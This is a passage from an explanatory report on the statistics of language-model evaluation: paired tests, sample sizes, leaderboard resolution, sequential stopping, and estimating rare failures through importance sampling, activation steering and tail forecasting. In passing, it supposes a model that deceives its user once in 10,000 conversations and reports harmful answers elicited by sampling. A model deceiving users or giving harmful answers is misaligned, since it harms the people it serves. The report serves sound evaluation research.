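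McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B, so the test compares the 60–40 split with 100 coin tosses. Equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 5 percent of the time, which is a p-value of about 0.05. An evaluator who ignored the pairing and compared 81 percent with 79 percent as if the models had faced different cases would get a p-value of 0.26. The paired test is much more sensitive because it removes the luck of drawing an easy or hard set of cases, which affects both models alike.

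The number of cases follows from the same idea. Score each case +1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if they agree. The average of these scores is the difference δ. The average of their squares is ψ, the share of cases on which the models disagree. The variance is therefore ψ − δ², and the standard error of the difference is √((ψ − δ²)/n). A test at the 5 percent level reports a difference when the observed gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the observed gap would fall short about half the time. For 80 percent power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.85, and solving for n gives:

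n ≈ 7.85(ψ − δ²)/δ²

To detect a 2-point difference between models that disagree on 10 percent of cases, an evaluator needs 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004)/0.0004, or about 1,950 shared cases. The models would disagree on about 195 of them, with the better model passing roughly 117 and the other passing 78. If each model ran its own separate cases, the sum of the two models' variances would replace 0.10 − 0.0004 in the formula. At pass rates near 80 percent that sum is about 0.32, so the same test would take about 6,300 cases per model, or 12,600 runs in total, compared with 3,900 runs when the models share cases.

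If cases can earn partial credit, the evaluator replaces ψ − δ² with the variance of the case-by-case differences. If the cases come in related groups, the evaluator also multiplies n by a design effect calculated from the differences instead of the scores.

### How often models disagree

Two models that each passed a random 80 percent of cases would disagree on 32 percent of them, and pairing would gain nothing. Real models tend to find the same cases hard, but the overlap varies widely. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared models ranked next to each other in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a suite of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and found that they disagreed on anywhere from 0.4 to 26 percent of questions. Two models from the same family, calme-3.1-78b and CalmeRys-78B-Orpo, were 1.7 points apart and disagreed on 3 percent of questions, so 778 questions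 would be enough to detect that gap. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz were 1.9 points apart but disagreed on 26 percent, so detecting their gap would take 5,787 questions.

The best source for ψ is a pilot, or earlier results from similar models. Without either, ψ can be estimated with a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many suites, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), where p is one model's pass rate. This implies that the models disagree on roughly 16 percent of cases at an 80 percent pass rate and 25 percent at a 50 percent pass rate, and that pairing typically halves the number of cases needed. Kotawala found nearly the same on other data, where the paired formula required a median of 2.15 times fewer cases. The 10 percent disagreement rate in the example above is therefore reasonable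 for fairly similar models but optimistic for an arbitrary pair. At the 16 percent from Wang's rule, the 2-point comparison would need about 3,140 cases.

Pairing probably helps less in simulated scenarios where an auditor model improvises, as in Petri. Two models can start from the same brief and face different conversations a few turns later, so pairing removes only the variation in difficulty that comes from the brief.

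### What a suite of a given size can detect

Solving the formula for the difference gives δ = √(7.85ψ/(n + 7.85)). In percentage points, the minimum detectable differences are:

| Cases | 5% disagreement | 10% | 20% | 30% | Separate cases, 80% pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | none | 8.5 | 12.1 | 14.8 | 15.8 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

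The "none" is there because models that disagree on 5 percent of cases can't be more than 5 points apart. On 100 cases that means about five disagreements, and even if all five favoured the same model, the p-value would be 0.0625. A significant result takes at least six disagreements, all in one direction. The formula also relies on a bell curve, which makes it unreliable when it predicts only ten or so disagreements, so simulation is safer there. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) introduced sk-power, an open-source Python library that simulates planned evaluations and estimates their minimum detectable differences.

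Many well-known suites can detect only fairly large differences. By Wang's rule, the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified can detect a gap of about 5 points between systems that pass around 80 percent of them. A 50-task version could detect a gap of about 16 points.

A test suite with too little statistical power is a problem whether or not the result is significant. Suppose a developer runs an old and a new model on 100 safety scenarios, the models disagree on 20 percent of them, and the new model's true failure rate is 5 points higher. The test would detect the increase only about one time in five, so a finding of "no significant increase in failures" would be accurate but offer almost no reassurance. Significant results can mislead too. With 500 cases and 10 percent disagreement, the test would detect a true 2-point difference about 29 percent of the time, and only when the observed difference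 was at least 2.8 points, so every correct detection would exaggerate the true difference.

### Repeated runs are worth more in comparisons

Repeated runs add little to a single score, but they matter more here, because pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty between cases and leaves the run-to-run noise of both models. For a paired comparison, Miller's formula is:

n = 7.85(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B)/δ²

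Here ω² is the variance of the true case-by-case differences, σ²_A and σ²_B are the two models' run-to-run variances, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of runs per case. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and both run-to-run variances are 1/6. With 198 questions, increasing the runs per question from one to ten lowers the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Unlimited runs would lower it only to 6.6.

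Wang found that run-to-run noise usually exceeds the remaining noise from the choice of questions once the comparison is paired. On HumanEval, these are the gaps that a typical pair of models needs for a p-value below 0.05:

| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged runs | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 8 |
| Paired, averaged runs | 2 to 4 |

These are thresholds for significance. For 80 percent power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times the threshold, or roughly 3 to 6 points in the last row. That is still a big improvement for a suite that is hard to extend.

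### An audit of two leaderboards

Kotawala checked whether public leaderboards have enough cases for the rankings they display. For each pair of models, Kotawala put the observed gap and disagreement rate into the paired formula and called the pair *unresolved* if the suite had fewer cases than the formula required.

One dataset came from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights. It covered five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks, which makes 10 pairs of models per task and 40 in total.

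| Gap between the models | Pairs | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points or less | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 |
| More than 5 points | 23 | 0 |

Four of the nine gaps between adjacent models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions. Kotawala ran four newer models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,350 MMLU-Pro questions and also could not resolve a 2.8-point gap between Llama-4-Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2.

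The gap between two models can be statistically significant and still unresolved, because significance requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors and resolving the pair requires 2.80. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning with 10,042 questions, gemma-7b led Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points. Only one of the two models was right on 544 of the questions, gemma-7b on 295 and Llama-3-8B on 249. One version of McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049 and an exact version gives 0.054, so whether the gap is significant depends on the version used. By the formula, resolving it would take 20,255 questions, about twice as many as the suite has. One of the four unresolved pairs on MMLU-Pro has a p-value of 0.007 and is only about a thousand questions short. The other three are not significant by any version of the test.

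The required number also becomes meaningless when the observed gap is close to zero. Two models differed by one question out of 1,267 on the Winogrande task, and the formula gives a required number of 2.4 million, far too many to write for such a small difference. The evaluator has to choose δ before the test, as the smallest difference that would change a decision.

When Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as clusters, the number of unresolved pairs rose from four to six. One of the added pairs had a 6.6-point gap. Because the lead was concentrated in certain subjects, the correction raised the number of questions needed from 433 to 13,621. The uncorrected numbers are good enough for a claim about these 14 subjects alone.

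Kotawala also warns about the shortcut of multiplying an unpaired sample size by 1 − ρ to get a paired one, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. The shortcut fails if the unpaired size accounts for only one model's variance, because the difference between the models has variance from both. With pass rates of 65 and 60 percent and a correlation of 0.3, the shortcut gives 515 cases when 1,028 are needed. An evaluator can check a sample-size calculator by entering those pass rates with no correlation. It should return about 1,470 cases per model. If it returns about 736, the shortcut will give half the cases needed.

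### Many comparisons at once

If an evaluator tests 40 pairs of equally good models at the 5 percent level, about two pairs will appear to differ by chance. The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number of cases by about 2.11. The 2-point example would then need about 4,100 shared cases instead of 1,950. On the Open LLM Leaderboard data, the correction raised the number of unresolved pairs from 11 to 14.

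In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) compared nine models' published scores on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, using Holm's method, a less strict correction for multiple comparisons than Bonferroni's. Nine models make 36 pairs to compare. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Each of the three would have been significant in a single unpaired test, with p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03. Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas could not pair the results by question. A paired test might well have shown some of these gaps to be significant.

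A developer who planned one comparison between a new model and its predecessor doesn't need the correction, but someone who looks through 36 pairs and reports the most striking gap does, even if the report mentions only that pair.

### Why repeated looks cause false positives

All these sample sizes apply when the evaluator fixes n, runs every case and tests once. In practice, results arrive gradually, and the evaluator may be tempted to stop as soon as one model appears to be ahead.

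The measured gap between two equally good models drifts up and down as results come in. An ordinary test allows a 5 percent chance that the gap is beyond the threshold at one particular moment. Checking repeatedly gives it more chances to cross the threshold, and stopping when it crosses turns a temporary lead into the final result. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is about 14 percent, and with ten it is about 19 percent. The problem is worse on leaderboards, which track several models. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models and checked their ranks 200 times. Intervals with a nominal error rate of 5 percent produced at least one false statement in 30 to 51 percent of runs.

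*Group-sequential tests*, long used in clinical trials, solve this by planning the looks in advance and applying a stricter threshold at each. Pocock's version uses the same threshold every time. For five looks, that threshold is a p-value of about 0.016, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5 percent.

Anytime-valid tests let an evaluator check the result after every case, without planning the checks in advance. *PACE* (2026) describes one for deciding whether to accept a proposed change to an AI agent. Both versions of the agent attempt the same cases, and the test ignores those on which they agree. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets a fixed fraction of the current total on the new version winning each disagreement. If the fraction is 0.2, a win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. The evaluator can accept the change as soon as the total reaches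 20. If the new version is no better than the old one, the total doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, or 5 percent, however long the test runs.

With that bet, a new version that wins 80 percent of disagreements reaches 20 after about 30, while one that wins 60 percent takes about 150. The best bet size depends on the unknown gap, so many methods spread the stake over several sizes, which slows them down. Khosravi and Huo extend the approach to whole leaderboards by running a separate bet for each ordered pair of models and ruling out any ranking that the combined evidence contradicts. An evaluator can also drop a model once its position is clear enough, without weakening the guarantee.

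On a fixed suite, these guarantees require the cases to run in random order. A suite sorted by topic or difficulty could produce a convincing early lead that reflects only the first few hundred cases.

Pilditch takes a Bayesian approach, in which the conclusions depend on the data and the prior but not on why testing stopped. This holds if the prior is reasonable, the cases come from a well-defined population and the model doesn't change during the test. The approach doesn't by itself limit false positives, so an evaluator who needs such a limit under repeated checking needs a test designed to provide it.

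### What early stopping saves

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) replayed results from a leaderboard of vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It used Pocock's method to compare 1,000 pairs of models from the top 50 on a benchmark of about 14,400 examples. When the models were more than 2 points apart, the test usually skipped at least 60 percent of the examples. When they were less than 1.2 points apart, the test was typically still inconclusive after the full set.

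Arviv and colleagues also tried a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, which separated 55 percent of the pairs, compared with 76 percent for the sequential test. The comparison is a little unfair, because the sequential test could use up to 14,400 examples on hard pairs. It still shows the weakness of using one small sample size for every comparison, since 1,200 examples are too many for some pairs and far too few for others. They did not correct for testing many pairs, so the savings would be smaller on a leaderboard with that correction.

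Close comparisons take fewer test cases if the evaluator doesn't need to pick a winner. Arviv and colleagues added a rule that stops the comparison once the two models are confidently within 2 points of each other, and near-ties finished much sooner. In another experiment, they tested only whether a new model was at least 2 points better than the current one, and stopped when the answer was yes or a yes had become unlikely. This took 63 percent of the examples on average.

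A test that lets the evaluator stop at any moment needs more cases than one with a few planned looks. In Kotawala's simulations, such an anytime-valid test needed on average 1.84 to 2.32 times as many cases as the fixed-size formula. An evaluator planning for a 2-point difference with 10 percent disagreement would need about 1,950 cases at a fixed size. If the real gap is 6 points, a fixed test designed for that gap would need only 210 cases, so the anytime-valid test would stop after roughly 390 to 490 and save about three-quarters of the planned runs. If the real gap is 2 points, the anytime-valid test would need about 3,600 to 4,500 cases, which may be more than the suite contains. On MMLU-Pro, one 1.9-point gap with an ordinary p-value below 0.0001 was still unresolved under the anytime-valid test. An evaluator who expects a close result and intends to run the whole suite anyway does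 better with one ordinary test at the end.

If an older model's score on the full suite is already known, only the new model has to run. The evaluator can estimate its score and stop when the interval around the estimate excludes the old score. Because the evaluator checks the interval repeatedly, it must be a *confidence sequence*, which stays valid however often it is checked. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, built such sequences for a single model, using earlier models' results to predict which questions the new one would answer correctly. Poor predictions make the interval shrink more slowly but don't make it invalid. In their simulations with 500 questions, no rule for choosing the next question was best throughout, and picking questions uniformly at random was often competitive with more elaborate rules.

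Early stopping also reduces total running time by less than it reduces the number of runs. An evaluator can launch a fixed suite all at once, but in a sequential test they have to wait for each batch to finish before deciding whether to start another. Ling and colleagues list this delay among the main drawbacks of sequential methods. Large batches reduce the delay but add some runs after the answer is already clear.

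## How many cases a rare behaviour needs

A model that deceives its user in one conversation out of 10,000 will probably get through a 500-case suite without a failure. The evaluator then has to work out what the absence of failures shows.

If a behaviour occurs at rate p and the cases are independent, each case has a 1 − p chance of showing nothing, and n cases all show nothing with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is:

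1 − (1 − p)^n

One hundred cases therefore give only a 63 percent chance of catching a 1-in-100 behaviour. Solving for n gives the number of cases needed:

| True rate | 50% chance of seeing it | 95% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,932 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,315 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 |

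If a behaviour is ten times rarer, an evaluation needs about ten times as many cases to have the same chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance from 95 to 99 percent takes only about 50 percent more cases.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose n cases produce no failures. The upper 95 percent limit is the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is:

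p ≈ 3/n

This is the *rule of three*. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it for side effects that never turned up in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* describes a version for other confidence levels, in which the 3 becomes 4.6 at 99 percent. The 3/n limit is one-sided. The exact interval allows 2.5 percent at each end, so its upper end is a little higher, at about 3.7/n.

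When a model has no failures on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, Kaur calculates an upper limit of 0.57 percent, or one in 174, on its failure rate. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 5,700 times a day. The result isn't evidence that the rate is that high, but it doesn't rule it out. Ruling out more than one failure a day would take about three million test cases without a failure, and the daily uses would have to resemble the test cases.

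A test that allows a few failures can still show that the rate is below 1 percent, but it needs more cases. It takes 299 cases with no failures, 473 with one or 628 with two. The evaluator has to choose the allowed number of failures in advance, because extending the test after each failure would eventually pass some models whose rate is too high.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a drug trial that found no adverse effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to an AI evaluation that finds no failures. If a judge model catches only 80 percent of failures, the upper limit on the failure rate after 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57 to 0.72 percent. If the test conversations stop after three turns, they provide little evidence of how the model behaves after thirty.

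### How much evidence a clean result carries

An upper limit doesn't tell a developer how far to change their mind. Kaur's answer is the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. In the main example, the model has either an elevated harm rate p or an acceptable rate half as high. For a clean result on n prompts, the likelihood ratio is:

Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n

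Multiplying the earlier odds of the elevated rate by Λ₀ gives the new odds. With 520 prompts and even starting odds, the probability of the elevated rate falls from 50 percent to about 7 percent when p is 1 percent (Λ₀ = 0.073), but only to about 44 percent when p is 0.1 percent (Λ₀ = 0.77).

Kaur works out how many clean prompts different standards require:

| Standard | p = 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
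|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of the elevated rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate p has under a 5% chance of a clean result | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The 299-prompt standard is another use of the rule of three and is based only on the elevated rate. The other rows also account for the possibility that an acceptable model fails, which could easily happen. A model with a 0.5 percent harm rate has only a 22 percent chance of giving no harmful responses on 299 prompts and a 7 percent chance on 520. A run with no harmful responses is therefore strong evidence at these rates, but a developer who requires one will reject most models that meet the target.

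Which row applies depends on how bad each of the two mistakes would be. If deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even, Kaur's rule is to deploy only when those odds have fallen to 1 to 100. That takes 915 clean prompts at a 1 percent rate, which is practical, but 92,097 at 0.01 percent, which is too many for most suites.

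With a maximum feasible number of prompts, N, the same formula gives a lowest rate at which a clean result can meet the standard. If τ is the factor by which the odds must fall (0.5 for halving them), and r is the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one, then:

p_min ≈ −ln τ/(N(1 − r))

With N at 100,000 and r at 0.5, testing can halve the odds only if the elevated rate is above about 1 in 72,000, and can reduce them to a tenth only if it is above about 1 in 22,000. Kaur concludes that for rates below the boundary, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

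The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption about budgets. It is too low for short questions that a program can mark and far too high for simulated conversations. With Petri's 181 scenarios, the boundary for halving the odds is about 1 in 130, even if every scenario gives the model an opportunity to show the behaviour.

### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

One failure in n prompts has a likelihood ratio of (1/r) × [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n − 1). Kaur compares this with the clean result and finds that they carry equal weight at a rate of about ln(1/r)/(2n(1 − r)). For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, that is 0.133 percent, or 1 in 750. At higher rates the clean sheet is the stronger evidence, and at lower rates the single failure is. Converted from Kaur's bits into factors, the evidence is:

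| Elevated rate (acceptable is half) | Clean sheet on 520 prompts | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards acceptable | 6.8 times towards acceptable |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards acceptable | 1.8 times towards acceptable |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards acceptable | 1.5 times towards elevated |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards acceptable | 1.95 times towards elevated |
| 0.001% | 1.003 times towards acceptable | 1.99 times towards elevated |

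In the top two rows, a single failure is evidence that the model is safer. We would expect 520 prompts to produce about five failures at a 1 percent rate and between two and three at 0.5 percent, so one failure fits the lower rate better.

At very low rates, a failure can shift the odds by at most a factor of two, because the hypothesised rates differ only by a factor of two. If the acceptable rate were a hundredth of the elevated one, a single failure could shift the odds by up to 100 times, and a failure and a run with no failures would carry equal weight at about 0.45 percent instead of 0.133 percent. If the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, one reproduced failure is nearly conclusive, while a run with no failures is almost no evidence.

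### Related prompts and imperfect judges

These calculations assume independent trials. If the 520 prompts are really 52 families of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the design effect is 1.9. Dividing by it leaves 274 effective prompts and raises the upper limit from 0.57 percent to about 1.1 percent. Kaur warns that this shortcut is only approximate when a test finds no failures, and recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each family has its own failure rate. For this example, the model gives a limit of about 0.82 percent, still well above 0.57.

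Reports often don't make clear what counts as one trial. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported four flagged prompts out of 328. That gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts flagged. But the model had answered every prompt five times, and in one flagged case about half of the answers were bad. Users see individual answers, but the share of bad ones can't be worked out from the published figures.

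The scoring rule also has to stay fixed, since it determines what counts as a failure. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers raises the failure rate p, and can raise it enough that a result with no failures becomes informative. But the evaluator is then measuring a milder and more common behaviour, which helps only if the severe failures rarely occur without the mild ones.

False alarms matter more as failures become rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and the true failure rate is one in 10,000, there will be about ten false alarms for every real failure. Someone has to check each flagged case before it can be counted as a failure.

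### Rare inputs and rare outputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs trigger it, or because the model seldom fails on any particular input. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied the second kind. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any tricks to get around refusals. One answer per request, using the likeliest word at each step, produced few failures. They then sampled 10,000 answers per request at temperature 1.0:

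| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one run | At least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

If a judge wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 as harmful, and each request gets 10,000 answers, the judge would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of requests even if the model refused every time. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms don't explain most of the higher figures, assuming the judge errs equally often on each model's answers.

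Small changes in wording can matter more than thousands of repeats. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times, without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request about spreading xenophobia, they estimated that Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer about once in eight million runs. For one paraphrase of that request, they estimated 28 percent. An evaluator who ran only the original wording a million times would probably have seen no harmful answers.

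### Sampling where the failures are

Measuring a rare failure rate takes many more cases than seeing one failure. An evaluator needs about 100 failures to get a standard error one-tenth the size of the rate. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that this takes 10 million random cases when the rate is 1 in 100,000.

They found a way to use fewer test cases, because failures tend to cluster. They wrote nine templates for school mathematics problems, with slots for names, objects and numbers, and generated about 100,000 problems from each. In a template about juggling, 82 percent of the failures of gpt-oss-20b occurred when one fraction was 2/7. In another, 86 percent of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B occurred when the second number in a ratio of sugar to water was 1.

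*Importance sampling* takes advantage of this by testing the failure-prone inputs more often and correcting for it afterwards. If P(z) is the probability of input z in the population of interest, Q(z) is its probability in the test, and f(z) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate is:

(1/n) × Σ f(zᵢ) × P(zᵢ)/Q(zᵢ)

Suppose 1 percent of inputs are risky, and the model fails on one in 1,000 of them and never on the rest. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. If the evaluator draws half the test cases from the risky 1 percent, the model fails on average once in 2,000 cases. Risky inputs are 50 times as common in the test as in the population, so the evaluator counts each failure as 1/50 of a failure, which gives the correct overall rate of 1 in 100,000. Finding 100 failures then takes about 200,000 cases instead of 10 million.

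The evaluator doesn't usually know in advance which inputs are risky. Kim and colleagues learn this with the *cross-entropy method*:

1. Draw a batch of problems, with every value of every slot equally likely, and record the failures.
2. For each slot, calculate how often each value appears among the failures, weighting each failure by P/Q.
3. Move the sampling probabilities a tenth of the way towards those shares.
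4. Repeat with the new probabilities, for ten rounds in total.
5. Mix in some uniform sampling, between 10 and 50 percent, so that every problem keeps a chance of selection and no failure gets an enormous weight.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template. Most others were between 1-fold and 20-fold. In the 156-fold case, a "failure" meant that the majority vote of 16 answers was wrong, which removes random errors and leaves systematic ones. With a vote of only four answers, the saving on the same template was 6 percent. People who use a single answer face both kinds of error, and Kim and colleagues expect the method to be less effective for them.

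The measured failure rates were also much higher than the 1 in 100,000 implied by the "five nines" (99.999 percent reliability) of the title. The 156-fold saving was for a rate of about 1 in 1,000, and the lowest rate the method measured was about 1 in 5,900. For nine combinations of model and template, eight-answer votes produced no failures in about 100,000 problems, so the method had nothing to learn from. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, even its largest batches, of 100,000 problems, would have only a 63 percent chance of containing at least one failure. Wu and Hilton (2024) noted in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that importance sampling over inputs has this problem generally, because it is at least as hard as finding an input that fails.

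Missing one kind of failure is more dangerous than finding no failures, because the estimate looks precise. Suppose a model fails in two ways, each responsible for half of a 1-in-100,000 rate. The learned distribution concentrates on one, and the other can appear only in the 10 percent of cases sampled uniformly. In 10,000 test cases, the chance of seeing the second kind is about 0.5 percent, so the estimate will nearly always be half the true rate, with a narrow interval around it. If the second kind does appear, its large weight makes the estimate about 100 times too high. The method is right only on average over many repetitions, so a single run is unreliable.

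Kim and colleagues had run every problem in advance, so they knew the true rate and could check how often their 99 percent intervals contained it. They counted savings only where the intervals did so about 99 percent of the time. An evaluator testing a new model doesn't know the true rate and can't make this check.

Applying importance sampling to alignment scenarios would require a template with slots, such as the model's role, the tools available and the level of supervision, and an estimate of how often each value occurs in use. The mathematics templates made every value equally likely. If those estimates are wrong, importance sampling gives a precise rate for a mix of situations that doesn't match real use.

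### Changing the model instead of the inputs

When a model rarely fails on a given input, an evaluator can sample from an altered version that fails more often. Angell and colleagues make harmful answers more likely by adding a vector to the model's internal activations. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could measure failure rates around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples produced no failures, so its estimates of much lower rates remain unchecked. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

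Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, retrain the model's weights. They train on a substitute signal, such as the probability of certain words, so training can start before anyone has seen a failure. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, because failures the original would never produce don't help estimate its failure rate. For one set of events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training. With GPT-2, 128 samples after training were enough to get within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95 percent of repetitions. Yang and colleagues tested models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, on events whose true rates they could calculate separately. The substitute signal has to cover every important way the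 failure can happen, because the penalty can't restore any that the signal leaves out.

Evaluators can also break a rare failure into more likely steps. If a behaviour requires five steps in sequence, and a tenth of the runs that reach each step pass it, the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, but a few hundred runs per step can measure each pass rate. This method, called *multilevel splitting*, needs a score that shows how close each run came to the failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied it to the internal activations of transformers with one to four layers. Splitting often beat the strongest existing method when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally. When underestimates were penalised much more, a method that tended to overestimate could do better. A developer deciding whether a catastrophic failure is rare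 enough to accept may prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

### Forecasting a large deployment from a small test

An evaluator can extrapolate from the riskiest cases in a small sample instead of measuring a rare failure directly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that one answer to it shows the behaviour. This probability can be measurable even for a query that has never produced a failure.

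Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). They assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ falls along a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least ψ. The parameters a and b are fitted to the ten highest scores in the test, and the line is then extended to larger n.

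Suppose the top query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the top query in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The top query in 10,000 would then have a probability of 10^−2.67, or 0.2 percent, and the top query in 100,000 would have one of 10^−1.78, or 1.7 percent.

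Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten:

| Misuse forecasts | Extreme-value method | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, highest elicitation probability | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
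| Share of those forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error, share of queries above a risk threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Average error, chance of any failure (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72 percent of the time, so if both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. When 900 queries were used to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the share within a factor of ten rose to 86 percent. Forecasts this accurate are good enough to warn a developer that failures are likely at scale, but they are a poor basis for claiming that a rate is below a particular limit.

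Testing 1,000 queries can also take more computation than that number suggests. For most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes a single pass through the model. Real failures can take many forms, and measuring their probability meant sampling 100 to 500 answers per query. In that smaller experiment, the method correctly predicted 75 percent of the time whether the highest probability would exceed one half. Angell and colleagues combined their importance sampling with a related forecast and got accurate predictions for unseen queries. The test was fairly easy because they split paraphrases of the same 309 requests at random between the queries used to make the forecast and the unseen ones.

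All these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model, users who find new applications for it, and failures with a specific trigger all break that assumption. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a certain phrase, and none of the 1,000 test queries contains it, their ten highest scores provide no information about that misbehaviour. Jones and colleagues tested extrapolations of up to three orders of magnitude, which is well short of billions of queries.

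### Finding failures and measuring their rate

A targeted search can find failures with far fewer test cases than random sampling. For example, an auditor model can write a scenario, read the tested model's response, and push further where that model seemed close to failing. But because the auditor chooses scenarios that look likely to fail, 40 failures in 200 scenarios would not mean that the tested model's failure rate is 20 percent.

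Importance sampling also favours inputs likely to cause failures, but the evaluator knows how much more often each input appeared in the test than in the population, and can weight the results to correct for this. When an auditor improvises, nobody knows the probability that it would write a particular scenario, or that a user would create the same situation, so the results can't be corrected this way. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too contrived ever to occur in use, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

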